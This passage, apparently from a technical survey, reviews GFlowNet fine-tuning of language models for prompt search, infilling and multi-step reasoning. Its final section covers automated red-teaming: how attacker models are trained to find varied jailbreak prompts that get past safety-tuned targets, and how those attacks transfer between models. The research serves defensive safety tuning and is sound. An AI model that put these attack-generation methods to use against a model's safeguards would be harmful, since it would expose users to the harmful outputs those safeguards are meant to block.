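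About half of the prompts in each update are new samples from the prompt-writing model, drawn at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2. The rest are drawn uniformly from a buffer of up to 1,000 earlier prompts. The model's instructions also include three earlier prompts, two drawn at random from the buffer and one taken from a list of the five best so far. The method refreshes these stored prompts after each update, which changes the model's input but not its parameters.

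Changing the instructions also changes the target, because the reward includes the reference model's probability of a prompt given those instructions. The method therefore recomputes this probability for old prompts but reuses their stored accuracy, which takes more compute to measure.

An ablation on 10 text-generation tasks measured how much replay and memory each contributed. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

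| Training | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| With replay | 75.2 | 80.2 |

Memory added 3.6 to 5.0 points, while replay added only 0.8 to 2.2. Memory drawn only from the five best prompts gave 74.5%, about the same as no memory, while memory drawn only from the larger buffer gave 78.4%. This fits the evidence that showing a model only its best texts can narrow the search, but most of the loss came from one task, where accuracy fell from 88% to 52%.

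Filling the buffer with prompts from the reference model before training also helped. Without this step, average accuracy was 74.3% instead of 80.2%, even with the same total number of sampled prompts. Again, one task accounted for more than half of the difference, and the average gain on the other nine was 2.5 points.

On six text classification tasks, the full method reached an average accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 75.8% for StablePrompt, which uses PPO and the same instructions but no memory. On 24 tasks that require working out an instruction from examples, the full method reached 65.0% and StablePrompt 57.7%. The GFlowNet loss may account for only part of these gains, since memory contributed more than replay in the ablation. These accuracies are for the best prompts found during a search whose target keeps changing, so they do not test whether the model samples prompts in proportion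 to their reward.

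## Does it help with infilling and hidden reasoning steps?

Sampling a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, is the same problem as filling in the missing sentence in the story about the hungry cat. In both cases, the developer knows the text before and after a gap and wants likely text for the middle. Hu and colleagues based their 2023 experiments on this similarity. GFlowNet fine-tuning did better than supervised fine-tuning at completing stories, at arithmetic and at classifying sentences from a few labelled examples, but the hidden texts were at most 25 tokens long. Later researchers worked on longer problems, mainly by treating a whole reasoning step as one action.

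### One formula for both tasks

Let x be the text before the gap, y the hidden text and a the text after it. In the cat story, x is the beginning and a the ending. In a reasoning problem, x is the question, y the reasoning and a the correct answer. A language model p reaches a through any of the possible middles, so

p(a | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · p(a | x, y)

If each term of this sum is the reward for its middle, the sum is the partition function Z. The target distribution is the posterior p(y | x, a), the probability of each middle y given the beginning x and the ending a. Hu and colleagues use the probability of the whole string, p(x y a), as the reward. This only multiplies every reward by p(x), which cancels when the rewards are normalized.

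Suppose the question is "Tom has 3 bags of 4 apples and eats 2. How many are left?" and the model can write three chains of thought.

| Reasoning | Chance of writing it | Chance of then answering 10 | Reward | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7, 7 − 2 = 5 | 50% | 2% | 0.01 | 3% |
| 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10 | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 75% |
| three bags of four, less two | 20% | 40% | 0.08 | 22% |

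Z is 0.36, the model's chance of answering correctly when it writes one chain and then an answer. If a trained policy samples chains from the posterior and the original model adds the answers, 76% of the answers are correct. Always writing the multiplication would raise this to 90%, so sampling from the posterior does not give the highest accuracy for a single attempt. With many attempts and a majority vote, the difference disappears on this question, because most of the sampled answers are 10.

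Hu and colleagues mention that the hidden part could be a tree or a set of statements instead of a string of words. In other research, models reason in continuous vectors instead of written tokens. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026), a paper on efficient latent reasoning, cites both that research and the GFlowNet papers.

### What the policy receives as input

For infilling, the policy's prompt contains both the beginning and the ending. Many sentences could fit between them, and the user wants to read the one the policy writes.

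In reasoning tasks, the user doesn't know the answer, so the policy receives only the question. Training uses known answers to compute the reward. After training, the policy writes reasoning for a new question, and the language model p continues from it to an answer. Hu and colleagues repeat this several times and combine the answers, which approximates an average over all possible chains of reasoning.

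This arrangement works only if each question has one correct answer. If the same beginning appeared in training with two different endings, a policy that received only the beginning would have two targets and could at best learn a compromise between them. The arrangement also makes the policy's task harder than it appears from the formula, because to match the target for a new question, the policy must have learned to recognise from the question alone which reasoning leads to the correct answer.

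### The sampler as half of expectation-maximisation

Training the policy leaves the language model p unchanged. To improve p too, a developer can use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. In the E-step, a GFlowNet policy can sample hidden texts from the posterior under the current p. The M-step is then ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains p to write those texts followed by the known answers.

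Repeated rounds of EM increasingly favour the best explanation. If, in the apples example, the M-step reproduces the proportions of the sampled chains exactly and leaves each chain's chance of answering 10 unchanged, the model's accuracy rises from 36% to 76% after one round and 84% after two. It approaches 90% as the multiplication chain replaces the others. After k rounds, each chain has weight p(y | x)·p(a | x, y)ᵏ, which is also the target for a reward temperature β of 1/k. A developer who wants varied reasoning would therefore have to stop early.

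In theory, exact expectation-maximization (EM) never lowers the probability of the training answers, but EM with an approximate sampler might. *GFlowPO* describes the work of Hu and colleagues as GFlowNets combined with EM, but only their classification experiment included an M-step, and they ran it once.

### Stories and sentences

For the infilling experiment, Hu and colleagues used ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories. The model received the first three sentences and the last one, and had to write the fourth, which often contains the story's turning point.

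No pretrained model they tried gave plausible stories a high probability, so they first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the entire training set and used it to compute the rewards. They then trained the policy on 900 stories, tested it on 100 others, and compared it with a prompted model and a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same 900 stories.

| Method | BERTScore | BLEU-4 | Coherence, rated by GPT-4 (1 to 5) |
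|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.081 ± 0.009 | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.094 ± 0.007 | 1.6 ± 0.8 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet | 0.184 ± 0.004 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 3.4 |

BERTScore uses word embeddings to compare the meaning of the generated sentence with that of the original. BLEU-4 counts word sequences the two sentences share. The improvement in BERTScore is many times larger than the reported variation, while the difference in BLEU-4 is too small to mean much. Stories with their original fourth sentence received an average coherence rating of 4.3.

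These results fit the method's aim of turning a model's ability to score a story into an ability to complete it.

Part of the improvement probably comes simply from the GFlowNet policy finishing its sentences, though. In the published examples, it usually stops after one sentence, whereas the prompted and supervised models often continue into a second and break off at the 25-token limit. A fragment in the middle makes any story less coherent. GPT-4 may also have rated the supervised model's typical fault more harshly because its instructions use one of that model's broken-off infills as the example of a score of 1, and the original sentence from the same story as the example of a 5.

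The GFlowNet's sentences don't always make sense. In one story, Jasmine can't find a pencil for her homework, and in the generated sentence her brother walks in and borrows her pencil. The experiment also doesn't show whether the sentences were more varied, because all three measures concern quality or similarity to one original sentence.

Hu and colleagues measured variety in a related task, writing the next sentence after a prompt. This task has no ending to fit, so the reward is the reference model's probability raised to the power 1/T. They took 1,000 prompts of one to three sentences from web pages, kept 50 for validation, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the rest. For each prompt, they drew eight sentences, recorded the log-probability of the most likely one, and measured the average distance between the sentences' embeddings.

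At low values of T, the GFlowNet found more likely sentences than the best standard method, diverse beam search, which extends several partial sentences in parallel while penalising similarity. With five times as many beams, diverse beam search found sentences about as likely as the GFlowNet's, but much less varied. For example, after a prompt about wanting hockey to become popular in Houston, it produced "That's why I'm here" and "That's why I'm doing this." The GFlowNet produced one short remark and one longer memory of visiting an ice arena. Some of the GFlowNet's advantage in likelihood may come from writing shorter sentences, since every extra token lowers a sentence's probability.

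*Flow of Spans* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, lets the model add several words at once by building a vocabulary of phrases from retrieved documents. The model can write "ABCD" as "AB" followed by "CD", or as "AB", "C" and "D". Because several paths now lead to the same text, text also needs the backward policy that corrects for a molecule's construction orders. The subtrajectory loss compares only points where the text forms complete sentences, so the reward model doesn't have to score partial sentences.

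*Flow of Spans* evaluates its phrase-based method with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human texts. With sampling restricted to the more likely tokens, an ordinary fine-tuned Transformer scored 23.4, the token-level method of Hu and colleagues scored 29.6, and the phrase-based method scored 31.7. This suggests that GFlowNet training can help with general writing and that using phrases helps a little more. However, the reward includes a model trained to distinguish human text from generated text, so the method is trained for something close to what MAUVE measures.

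### Short reasons and sums

For the film-review task, Hu and colleagues used the same version of GPT-J as in the random-number test. Without examples, the model was right 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. GFlowNet training beat supervised fine-tuning with 10 and 20 labels, but not with 50.

The M-step raised accuracy from 71.4% to 75.2% with 10 labels and from 87.7% to 89.9% with 50, but lowered it from 81.1% to 78.7% with 20. The paper's introduction reports a 10.9-point improvement over supervised fine-tuning with 10 labels, but that figure includes the M-step. The GFlowNet alone improved accuracy by 7.1 points.

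The policy wrote 10 reasons for each sentence, and the majority verdict became the answer. If varied reasoning is useful, this vote should do better than a single reason. The only direct comparison used models trained without ready-made reasons in the replay buffer, and voting added 0.8, 2.8 and 1.6 points with 10, 20 and 50 labels. Only the gain with 20 labels is larger than the reported variation, and it is still small compared with the improvement over the untrained model's 51.7%. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from learning to write a useful reason rather than from averaging over different ones.

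The largest improvements came on the arithmetic task, where the hidden text is a plan for using a calculator. When the model writes an equals sign, the calculator works out the last two-term expression and appends the result. On problems with four numbers, the model was right 75.4% of the time with GFlowNet fine-tuning and 19.6% with supervised fine-tuning, though the size of this advantage depended on the worked solutions in the replay buffer.

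We can learn little from these scores about how varied the model's reasoning is. Hu and colleagues combined 10 answers per problem, but they sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes token choice nearly deterministic. If one token has a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, this setting raises the first to 98%. The result shows that the model learned a good procedure that extends to longer problems, which would be valuable even if it had learned only one way to solve each problem.

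Hu and colleagues acknowledge that exploration remains an open problem when the hidden text is more complex. They also point out that their method improves how a model uses its knowledge but does not add to that knowledge.

### Treating a whole step as one action

*Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) and *Accurate and Diverse LLM Mathematical Reasoning via Automated PRM-Guided GFlowNets* (Younsi, Abubaker and colleagues, 2025) divide a solution into steps, such as one move in a puzzle or one line of a calculation. For ordinary text, this grouping doesn't change the trajectory balance loss, because a step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

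Subtrajectory balance involves far fewer segments and rewards when each action is a whole reasoning step instead of a token. If every token is an action, as in the version of Hu and colleagues, a 200-token solution has 20,100 segments and needs 201 rewards. If the same solution is divided into eight steps, it has 36 segments and needs nine rewards. A partial solution is also much easier to judge when it ends with a complete step than when it breaks off in the middle of a word.

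Younsi and colleagues use this version, with rewards from a process reward model that estimates how likely a step is to lead to a correct solution. To create training data without human labels, they had a language model finish each partial solution 96 times and recorded the fraction of correct final answers. By reusing steps from these attempts and grouping similar ones, they expanded about 100,000 examples to 2.1 million.

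The reward for a complete solution is the product of its steps' values. Five steps rated 0.9 each give a reward of 0.59, while ten such steps give 0.35, so the target distribution favours solutions with fewer steps even when every step is equally good.

For BlocksWorld, a puzzle about moving coloured blocks into a required arrangement, Yu and colleagues make a larger change by giving their policy only the current position of the blocks and the goal, without the earlier moves. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They use trajectory balance with a backward policy that gives every possible predecessor of a position equal probability, and they estimate log Z from a group of attempts.

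Their reward for a plan with moves m₁, …, m_n is

R = 100·[goal reached] + 1.5·Σ −1/log p(m_t)

where the bracket is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and p(m_t) is the language model's probability of the move in the current position. A move with a probability of 50% adds about 2 to the reward, one with 90% adds 14, and one with 99% adds 149. A single move that the model is almost certain to make can therefore count for more than solving the puzzle. Yu and colleagues report that giving this bonus too much weight lowers accuracy.

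The algorithm also searches for good plans. After each batch, it takes the plan with the highest reward, replaces the last few moves with random legal ones, and keeps the new plan if its reward is higher. This search takes little compute because the language model doesn't have to generate the new moves.

### How well did steps work?

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on six tasks, with 15 to 50 training problems for each. The table covers five of them. Game of 24 requires combining four numbers to make 24, the cube is a 2×2 version of Rubik's Cube, 1D-ARC is a set of pattern puzzles, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. The baseline is supervised fine-tuning, except for 1D-ARC, where it is chain-of-thought prompting.

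| Task | Attempts per problem | Baseline accuracy (%) | Step-level GFlowNet accuracy (%) | Baseline solutions found | GFlowNet solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld, six moves | 40 | 34.7 | 78.4 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| Game of 24 | 20 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Cube | 10 | 1.8 | 10.9 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 1D-ARC | 20 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 1.13 | 1.26 |

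The last two columns give the average number of different correct solutions per problem, counting only problems that the method solved at least once. For GSM8K, people compared the solutions to 50 problems.

"Accuracy" here means the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, which gives varied models an advantage. A model with an independent 5% chance of success on every attempt would solve 87% of problems within 40 attempts. A model that always solves the same 35% of problems and never solves the rest would score 35%, although its average attempt is seven times as likely to succeed. This measure is sensible if a program can check the answers, as it can for these puzzles, but it's less useful to someone who needs one reliable answer.

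Training on BlocksWorld took 6,833 seconds, compared with 1,741 for PPO and 196 for supervised fine-tuning. The improvement depended heavily on the search and the bonus for probable moves. Accuracy on six-move problems fell from 78.4% to 53.9% without the search, and to 30.3% without either. The token-level method of Hu and colleagues, which started from the supervised model in this comparison, reached 40.7%. Treating steps as actions therefore does not explain the improvement by itself. Good exploration and feedback on individual moves seem to have mattered more.

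Some of what the model learned carried over to longer problems. After training on four-move problems, it solved 65.7% of six-move ones, compared with 28.3% for supervised fine-tuning and 34.3% for a method that searches through possible plans when it receives each problem. The search method did better when the model was trained on two-move problems and tested on four-move ones, solving 81.0% compared with the model's 71.4%.

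In the sixth task, PrOntoQA, each question has only one valid chain of reasoning, so learning several solutions to a question can't explain a difference between methods. On familiar topics, the step-level GFlowNet got 54.6% of proofs correct, almost the same as the 54.0% for STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts. On unfamiliar topics, the GFlowNet got 63.1% of conclusions and 28.9% of proofs correct, compared with 50.1% and 24.6% for STaR. One possible cause of this advantage is the reward, which gives credit for each correct step even if the whole chain fails.

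Younsi and colleagues tested their method on ordinary mathematics with two Llama models, training on 10,000 questions. PPO used the same process reward model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Before training | PPO | Step-level GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, MATH Level 5 | 14.46 | 15.32 | 17.05 |
| 3 billion parameters, SAT | 65.6 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, GSM8K | 67.8 | 68.4 | 68.5 |
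| 8 billion parameters, MATH Level 5 | 17.96 | 18.44 | 18.67 |
| 8 billion parameters, SAT | 81.2 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | 78.1 | 79.1 | 79.0 |

The GFlowNet was level with PPO on GSM8K and only 0.23 points ahead on MATH Level 5 with the larger model. Its clearest advantage was on the SAT questions, but that test seems to have been small. All six SAT percentages are consistent with 160 graded answers, which would give each a standard error of about 3 to 4 points. Younsi and colleagues report no error bars. Preparing the shared reward model took about four hours on eight GPUs, after which GFlowNet training took about one hour and PPO about two.

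A proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, either passes or fails a computer check, so there is no need to estimate whether its reasoning is sound. A prover usually combines a language model that suggests the next step with a search through those suggestions, and the search gains little if the suggestions are all alike. In *Proof Flow*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a GFlowNet objective to fine-tune a model that suggests proof steps. They describe their work as a proof of concept, and their early results show potential for improving a model's performance as part of a search.

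### Different solutions or different wording?

A GFlowNet samples texts in proportion to reward, but the same solution can be worded in many ways. Suppose a problem can be solved by two methods, the first with 100 possible wordings and the second with 10. If every wording has the same reward, a perfectly trained policy will use the first method about 91% of the time, even though it can produce 110 different texts.

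When the reward includes a reference model, each method's share still depends on all its wordings, but each wording is weighted by its probability under that model. Younsi and colleagues use a product of process rewards with no reference term, so their target gives a clumsy wording the same weight as a natural one if both get the same rating.

The measure of variety is the average similarity between the embeddings of reasoning steps, which was 0.80 for the original 3-billion-parameter model, 0.82 after PPO and 0.78 after GFlowNet training. The small drop after GFlowNet training could come from new methods, new phrasing or irrelevant remarks, and the measure cannot distinguish between them. It also does not check whether the solutions are correct.

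In the film-review task, the most common reasons for each label differ in wording but hardly in reasoning. After training on 50 labels, the three most common reasons for objective sentences were "about a factual event", "describing a factual event" and "based on a factual statement", which together made up 31% of the output. For subjective sentences, "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience" made up 52%. Several of these reasons come close to restating the label.

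BlocksWorld gives better evidence because a plan consists of standard moves. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the red block has to go on top of the blue one, and their model produced two clearly different plans. One put the blue block on the table (47% probability) and the other put it on the orange block (46%).

However, the model found an average of only 1.33 solutions per solved six-move problem in 40 attempts, so at most a third of the solved problems yielded more than one. Yu and colleagues don't give the total number of valid plans, so it's unclear whether the model missed many or there were few to find. PPO averaged 1.08 solutions, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, averaged 1.05 despite solving 93.9% of the problems.

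In Game of 24, however, GPT-4o outperformed the step-level GFlowNet. With five examples in its prompt and no special training, GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and found an average of 1.61 solutions for each one it solved. The step-level GFlowNet solved 48% and found an average of 1.30. A more capable model can be better on both measures, so these results support only the conclusion that GFlowNet training made an 8-billion-parameter model more varied than other ways of training the same model.

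School mathematics is the hardest case to judge, because two solutions can be arranged differently but use the same method. Human judges counted an average of 1.26 distinct methods per problem for the GFlowNet and 1.13 for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o's counts were higher and closer together, at 1.72 and 1.63, which suggests that it often treated rewording as a new method. Its instructions may have contributed, because in one of their examples an unfinished solution and a complete one to the same problem count as two distinct methods.

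## Does it find more varied attacks in red-teaming?

In most published comparisons, attackers trained with GFlowNet methods found more varied attacks than reward-maximising ones. But trajectory balance alone also often produced a narrow set of prompts. The largest gains came from additions to it: a round of supervised training, a target model that changes during the search, and a better fluency test.

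Developers use red-teaming to find harmful behaviour before they release a model. They then usually fine-tune the model to refuse the prompts that testers found, which is called safety tuning. If those prompts are all variants of one attack, the model learns to refuse that attack and little else, so testers want many different attacks.

In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is harmful. If the attacker is trained only to maximise this probability, it gets no extra reward for finding another attack once one works every time. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against Gemma 2B with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. The attacker ended up writing almost identical prompts, which succeeded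 98% of the time against Gemma 2B but never against nine of the ten other models tested.

### Search with a GFlowNet, then imitate what it found

Lee and colleagues instead train the attacker to sample prompts in proportion to a reward. If y is the attack prompt and z the target's reply, the reward is

R(y) = π_ref(y)^(1/γ) · exp(r(y)/β)

where the score r(y) is the average of log p(harmful | y, z) over several replies. The reference model keeps prompts natural, because simple filters can catch unnatural ones. The setting γ controls how much this counts.

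The experiments used β = 0.1, γ = 1 and five replies per prompt. With this β, halving the classifier's probability divides the reward by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities also favours attacks that work reliably. If four replies get a probability of 0.9 and one gets 0.01, the prompt gets the same reward as one whose replies all get 0.37, even though its replies average 0.72.

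The attacker was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, first fine-tuned on 3,003 known harmful prompts. It then trained with trajectory balance and a learned Z. About half of the training texts came from a replay buffer, and the rest came from the current policy at various sampling temperatures.

The GFlowNet worked well against two models with little safety training, but much less well against safety-tuned models such as Gemma 2B, where only 12% of its prompts succeeded. Lee and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on safety-tuned models are too rare to give the attacker much feedback.

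The reward was also hard to balance. In one of the paper's examples, two prompts get almost the same toxicity score, but their log-probabilities under the reference model are −83 and −26. With γ = 1, the second is more than 10²⁴ times as likely as the first under the target distribution. Lowering β can't close this gap, because the toxicity scores are almost equal. It also pushes the attacker towards strange text that the classifier overrates. Raising γ narrows the gap but weakens the incentive to write natural text.

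Poor settings may not be the whole explanation, though. The attacker's starting model succeeded against Gemma about 4% of the time (15% according to an appendix table). Suppose those successful prompts get a probability of 0.9 and all others get 0.1. At β = 0.1, successful attacks would make up more than 99.9% of the target distribution. A success rate of 12% suggests that the attacker was still far from that distribution when training ended.

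Lee and colleagues address this with a second, supervised stage. They collect every prompt from the GFlowNet's training run that has a toxicity score above 0.7 and a reference log-probability above −100. They then return to the starting model and fine-tune it to imitate these prompts. Each prompt counts equally, so a ratio of 10²⁴ between two good attacks disappears. This stage took about 2 hours, compared with 42 for the GFlowNet stage.

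When Lee and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 1, the GFlowNet alone lost much of either its variety or its success rate. Adding the supervised stage made the results far less sensitive to β. It also made the attacker easy to adapt to a new target model, since the team only had to rescore the stored prompts against that model and repeat the supervised stage.

However, the final attacker imitates the attacks the GFlowNet found, rather than sampling in proportion to the reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GFlowNets are useful for searching than that they work as finished samplers.

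### Transfer and safety tuning

Against Llama 3.1 8B, 81% of the two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded, and the average cosine distance between their embeddings was 0.83. Replacing GPT-2 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the attacker raised the success rate to 93% without reducing variety.

The next table shows success rates in percent for attackers trained or prompted to attack Gemma 2B. The novelty version of PPO adds rewards for prompts that differ from earlier ones.

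| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with five examples | 18.3 | 7.7 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 90.8 |
| PPO with novelty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.6 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised stage | 85.2 | 22.9 | 52.0 | 66.6 |

The two-stage method had the best transfer results on nine of the ten other models, all except Mistral. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 7B succeeded against GPT-4o.

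Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma for each method to refuse 1,024 of that method's prompts. Tuning on the two-stage prompts cut the two-stage attacker's success rate from 85% to 4%, the plain GFlowNet's from 12% to 0.7%, and example-based prompting's from 18% to 1.7%. Against copies tuned on other methods' prompts, 81% to 92% of the two-stage attacks still succeeded.

Attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and PPO, failed against every tuned copy of the model, so the resistance to them that the paper stresses doesn't favour any of the training sets. The experiment also can't isolate the value of variety, because the competing sets either contained few successful attacks or mostly repeated a single attack.

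Safety tuning changed Gemma's scores on six general benchmarks by about one point at most. Those benchmarks don't directly test whether the model now refuses harmless requests.

### Retraining the target during the search

A GFlowNet attacker can still keep returning to one kind of harm. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give examples in which all of its prompts seek private information about people. Their method changes the target model during the search, in five rounds:

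1. Train the attacker and store the prompts that succeed.
2. Fine-tune the target to refuse all the prompts stored so far.
3. Reset the attacker to the reference model and empty its replay buffer.

A final attacker then learns by imitation from the prompts of all five rounds.

Suppose privacy attacks have a total reward of 90, insults 9 and weapons questions 1. Once the target model refuses nearly all the privacy attacks, a perfect sampler would write insults about 90% of the time and weapons questions about 10%. If the model then refuses nearly all the insults too, most of the remaining reward is for weapons questions. A perfect sampler would have written some of these from the start, but an attacker that had come to write only privacy attacks might never find them.

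Yun and colleagues tested this on four target models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and gave every reinforcement learning method the same number of reward queries. They tuned each target on one method's prompts and attacked it with another's. On the smallest target, 31% of the new method's attacks got past a model tuned on GFlowNet prompts, while 0.07% of GFlowNet attacks got past a model tuned on the new method's prompts.

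The paper presents the difference between 31% and 0.07% as a gain of more than 400 times. But if each of the three runs tested 1,024 prompts, 0.07% is about two successes. The 31% also has a standard deviation of 26 points. The averages over all four targets, 28% and 0.24%, are steadier. They still show a clear advantage, which the absolute difference describes better than the ratio.

The new method's attacks were more varied but somewhat less effective against the original targets, succeeding 89% of the time on average, compared with 97% for the GFlowNet. Training took only 6% longer. The main comparison doesn't separate the gain from retraining the target from the gain from restarting the attacker. The idea also improved REINFORCE and PPO, so it isn't specific to GFlowNets.

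### Comparing pairs of prompts to remove Z

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, changed the loss and the reward instead. They say GFlowNet attackers are unstable because the learned Z may be wrong, the same prompt can get different rewards when the target's replies vary, and classifiers often give gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 to 0.3.

Their contrastive trajectory balance avoids Z by comparing two texts. Let f(y) = log π(y) − log R(y). The residual of ordinary trajectory balance is log Z + f(y). The same log Z appears in the residuals of y₁ and y₂, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

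L_CTB = (f(y₁) − f(y₂))² = (log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] − log[R(y₁)/R(y₂)])²

In the drinks example, coffee has six times the reward of water. Under a uniform policy, the loss for this pair is (0 − log 6)², or 3.2. The loss reaches zero when coffee is six times as likely as water.

If the loss is zero for every pair, f(y) is the same for all texts, so the policy is proportional to the reward. The loss therefore has the same solution as trajectory balance, but doesn't require computing Z.

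Averaged over all pairs in a batch, this loss is twice the log-variance loss, which estimates log Z from the batch. Writing the loss in pairs allows training to skip some of them. Kwon and colleagues ignore pairs whose log-rewards differ by no more than 0.5, so that one reward is at most about 1.65 times the other. If the two log-rewards contain independent noise, the noise variances add when one is subtracted from the other, so a small difference may be mostly noise.

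Skipping pairs doesn't change the solution as long as a chain of remaining comparisons connects every pair of texts. For example, two equally good attacks can reach equal probabilities if each is compared with the same poor one.

The method also replaces the reference model's factor in the reward with a fluency filter. The filter averages the reference log-probabilities of a prompt's seven least likely tokens and cuts the reward to nearly zero if the average is too low. A prompt can therefore be long or contain a rare name without losing reward.

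The main test used an attacker and a target with 1.5 billion parameters each. Each method generated 1,024 prompts, and the researchers clustered the successful ones by embedding similarity. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker trained with GRPO against other models, and Rainbow Teaming evolves prompts across a grid of topics and styles.

| Method | Success rate (%) | Clusters of successful attacks | Average embedding distance |
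|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 2.5 | 21 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 91.7 | 3 | not reported |
| PPO with novelty | 36.8 | 4 | not reported |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4 | 75 | 0.80 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1 | 33 | 0.79 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8 | 18 | 0.33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6 | 134 | 0.48 |

(Rainbow Teaming's success rate is doubtful, because another table in the paper lists only 38 successful prompts, or 3.7%.)

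Stable-GFlowNet found over seven times as many clusters of attacks as the GFlowNet, at almost the same success rate.

| Reward | Loss | Clusters | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity × reference model | trajectory balance, learned Z | 14 | not reported |
| Toxicity × reference model | contrastive | 20 | not reported |
| Toxicity with fluency filter | trajectory balance, learned Z | 67 | 85.8 |
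| Toxicity with fluency filter | log Z estimated by batch mean | 106 | 91.4 |
| Toxicity with fluency filter | contrastive | 108 | 82.9 |
| Toxicity with fluency filter | contrastive, pairs skipped | 121 | 92.2 |

The fluency filter alone raised the count from 14 to 67. Removing the learned Z brought it to between 106 and 110, whether the researchers used pairs, the batch mean or the batch median. Without the reference model or a filter, neither loss produced a successful attack.

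The batch-mean and contrastive losses should behave almost identically, but their success rates differ by 8.5 points. Unless the implementations differed in some other way, this gap suggests how noisy the table's results are. Skipping pairs gained 13 clusters, which is about one standard deviation of the main result, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

Under the new reward, a fluent prompt with a toxicity of 0.9 should be only nine times as likely as a fluent prompt with 0.1. Harmless fluent sentences vastly outnumber successful attacks, so a policy that really sampled in proportion to this reward would probably succeed much less than 93% of the time. Kwon and colleagues say that finding many good attacks matters more here than matching the whole distribution.

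Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 23% of the time against a target tuned on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.03% of the time against a target tuned on Stable-GFlowNet prompts. Stable-GFlowNet's advantage was smaller on four models that it hadn't trained against. It found the most attack clusters on all four, but on three of the models its lead over the next method was smaller than the standard deviation of its own results.

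### Do these measures count distinct weaknesses?

Average embedding distance can be misleading. An attacker that alternates between two prompts 0.96 apart would average 0.48, the same as Stable-GFlowNet with its 134 clusters. *AutoPI* (2026), which studies malicious instructions hidden in material that AI agents read, warns that small changes in wording can also inflate the distance. Before comparing attacks, it replaces their goals, names and account numbers with placeholders, so that only differences in method count.

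*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also separates method from topic, by comparing only attacks that seek the same harmful behaviour. It measures how much of the untrained attacker's variety remains after training.

Cluster counts depend on how many attacks succeed. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes in 75 clusters, so nearly every successful attack was different, whereas Stable-GFlowNet had about 950 successes in 134 clusters. Stable-GFlowNet is better for a tester who can try only 1,024 prompts, but its attacks are more repetitive. The counts also depend on the clustering algorithm. One alternative reduced Jailbreak-R1's count from 78 to 8 in a single run, though Stable-GFlowNet had many more clusters than the GFlowNet under all three algorithms tested.

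Yun and colleagues found that attacks with large embedding distances could still belong to the same category of harm. They therefore propose a categorical distance, the probability that two randomly chosen attacks fall into different categories. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name Gini-Simpson index and points out that it gives little weight to rare categories. If 97 of 100 attacks fall into one category and the other three each fall into a category of their own, the index is only 0.06, even though a tester may care most about those three.

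By this standard, Stable-GFlowNet's variety looks more modest. Its attacks covered seven categories, compared with four for the GFlowNet, and violent crime was the most common.

The category of harm doesn't show how an attack works, so Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine 14 categories of harm with 11 attack styles, such as role play or technical jargon, into a grid of 154 cells. They train four attackers with a GFlowNet loss, reward each attack for matching a requested cell, and keep a separate replay buffer for every cell. They report 28% better coverage than earlier methods, including the GFlowNet of Lee and colleagues. However, the training rewards the same categories that the evaluation counts. *AutoPI* calls this circularity and checks for it with a measure that doesn't use the categories.

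The same method can get very different diversity scores in different papers. Rainbow Teaming scored below 0.001 in *OpenRT* (2026), which tested many attack methods, but 0.79 in the Stable-GFlowNet experiments. Cross-attack tests give more direct evidence of distinct weaknesses because they measure whether fixing one set of failures also fixes another. However, their results also depend on how broadly the target generalises from its refusals.

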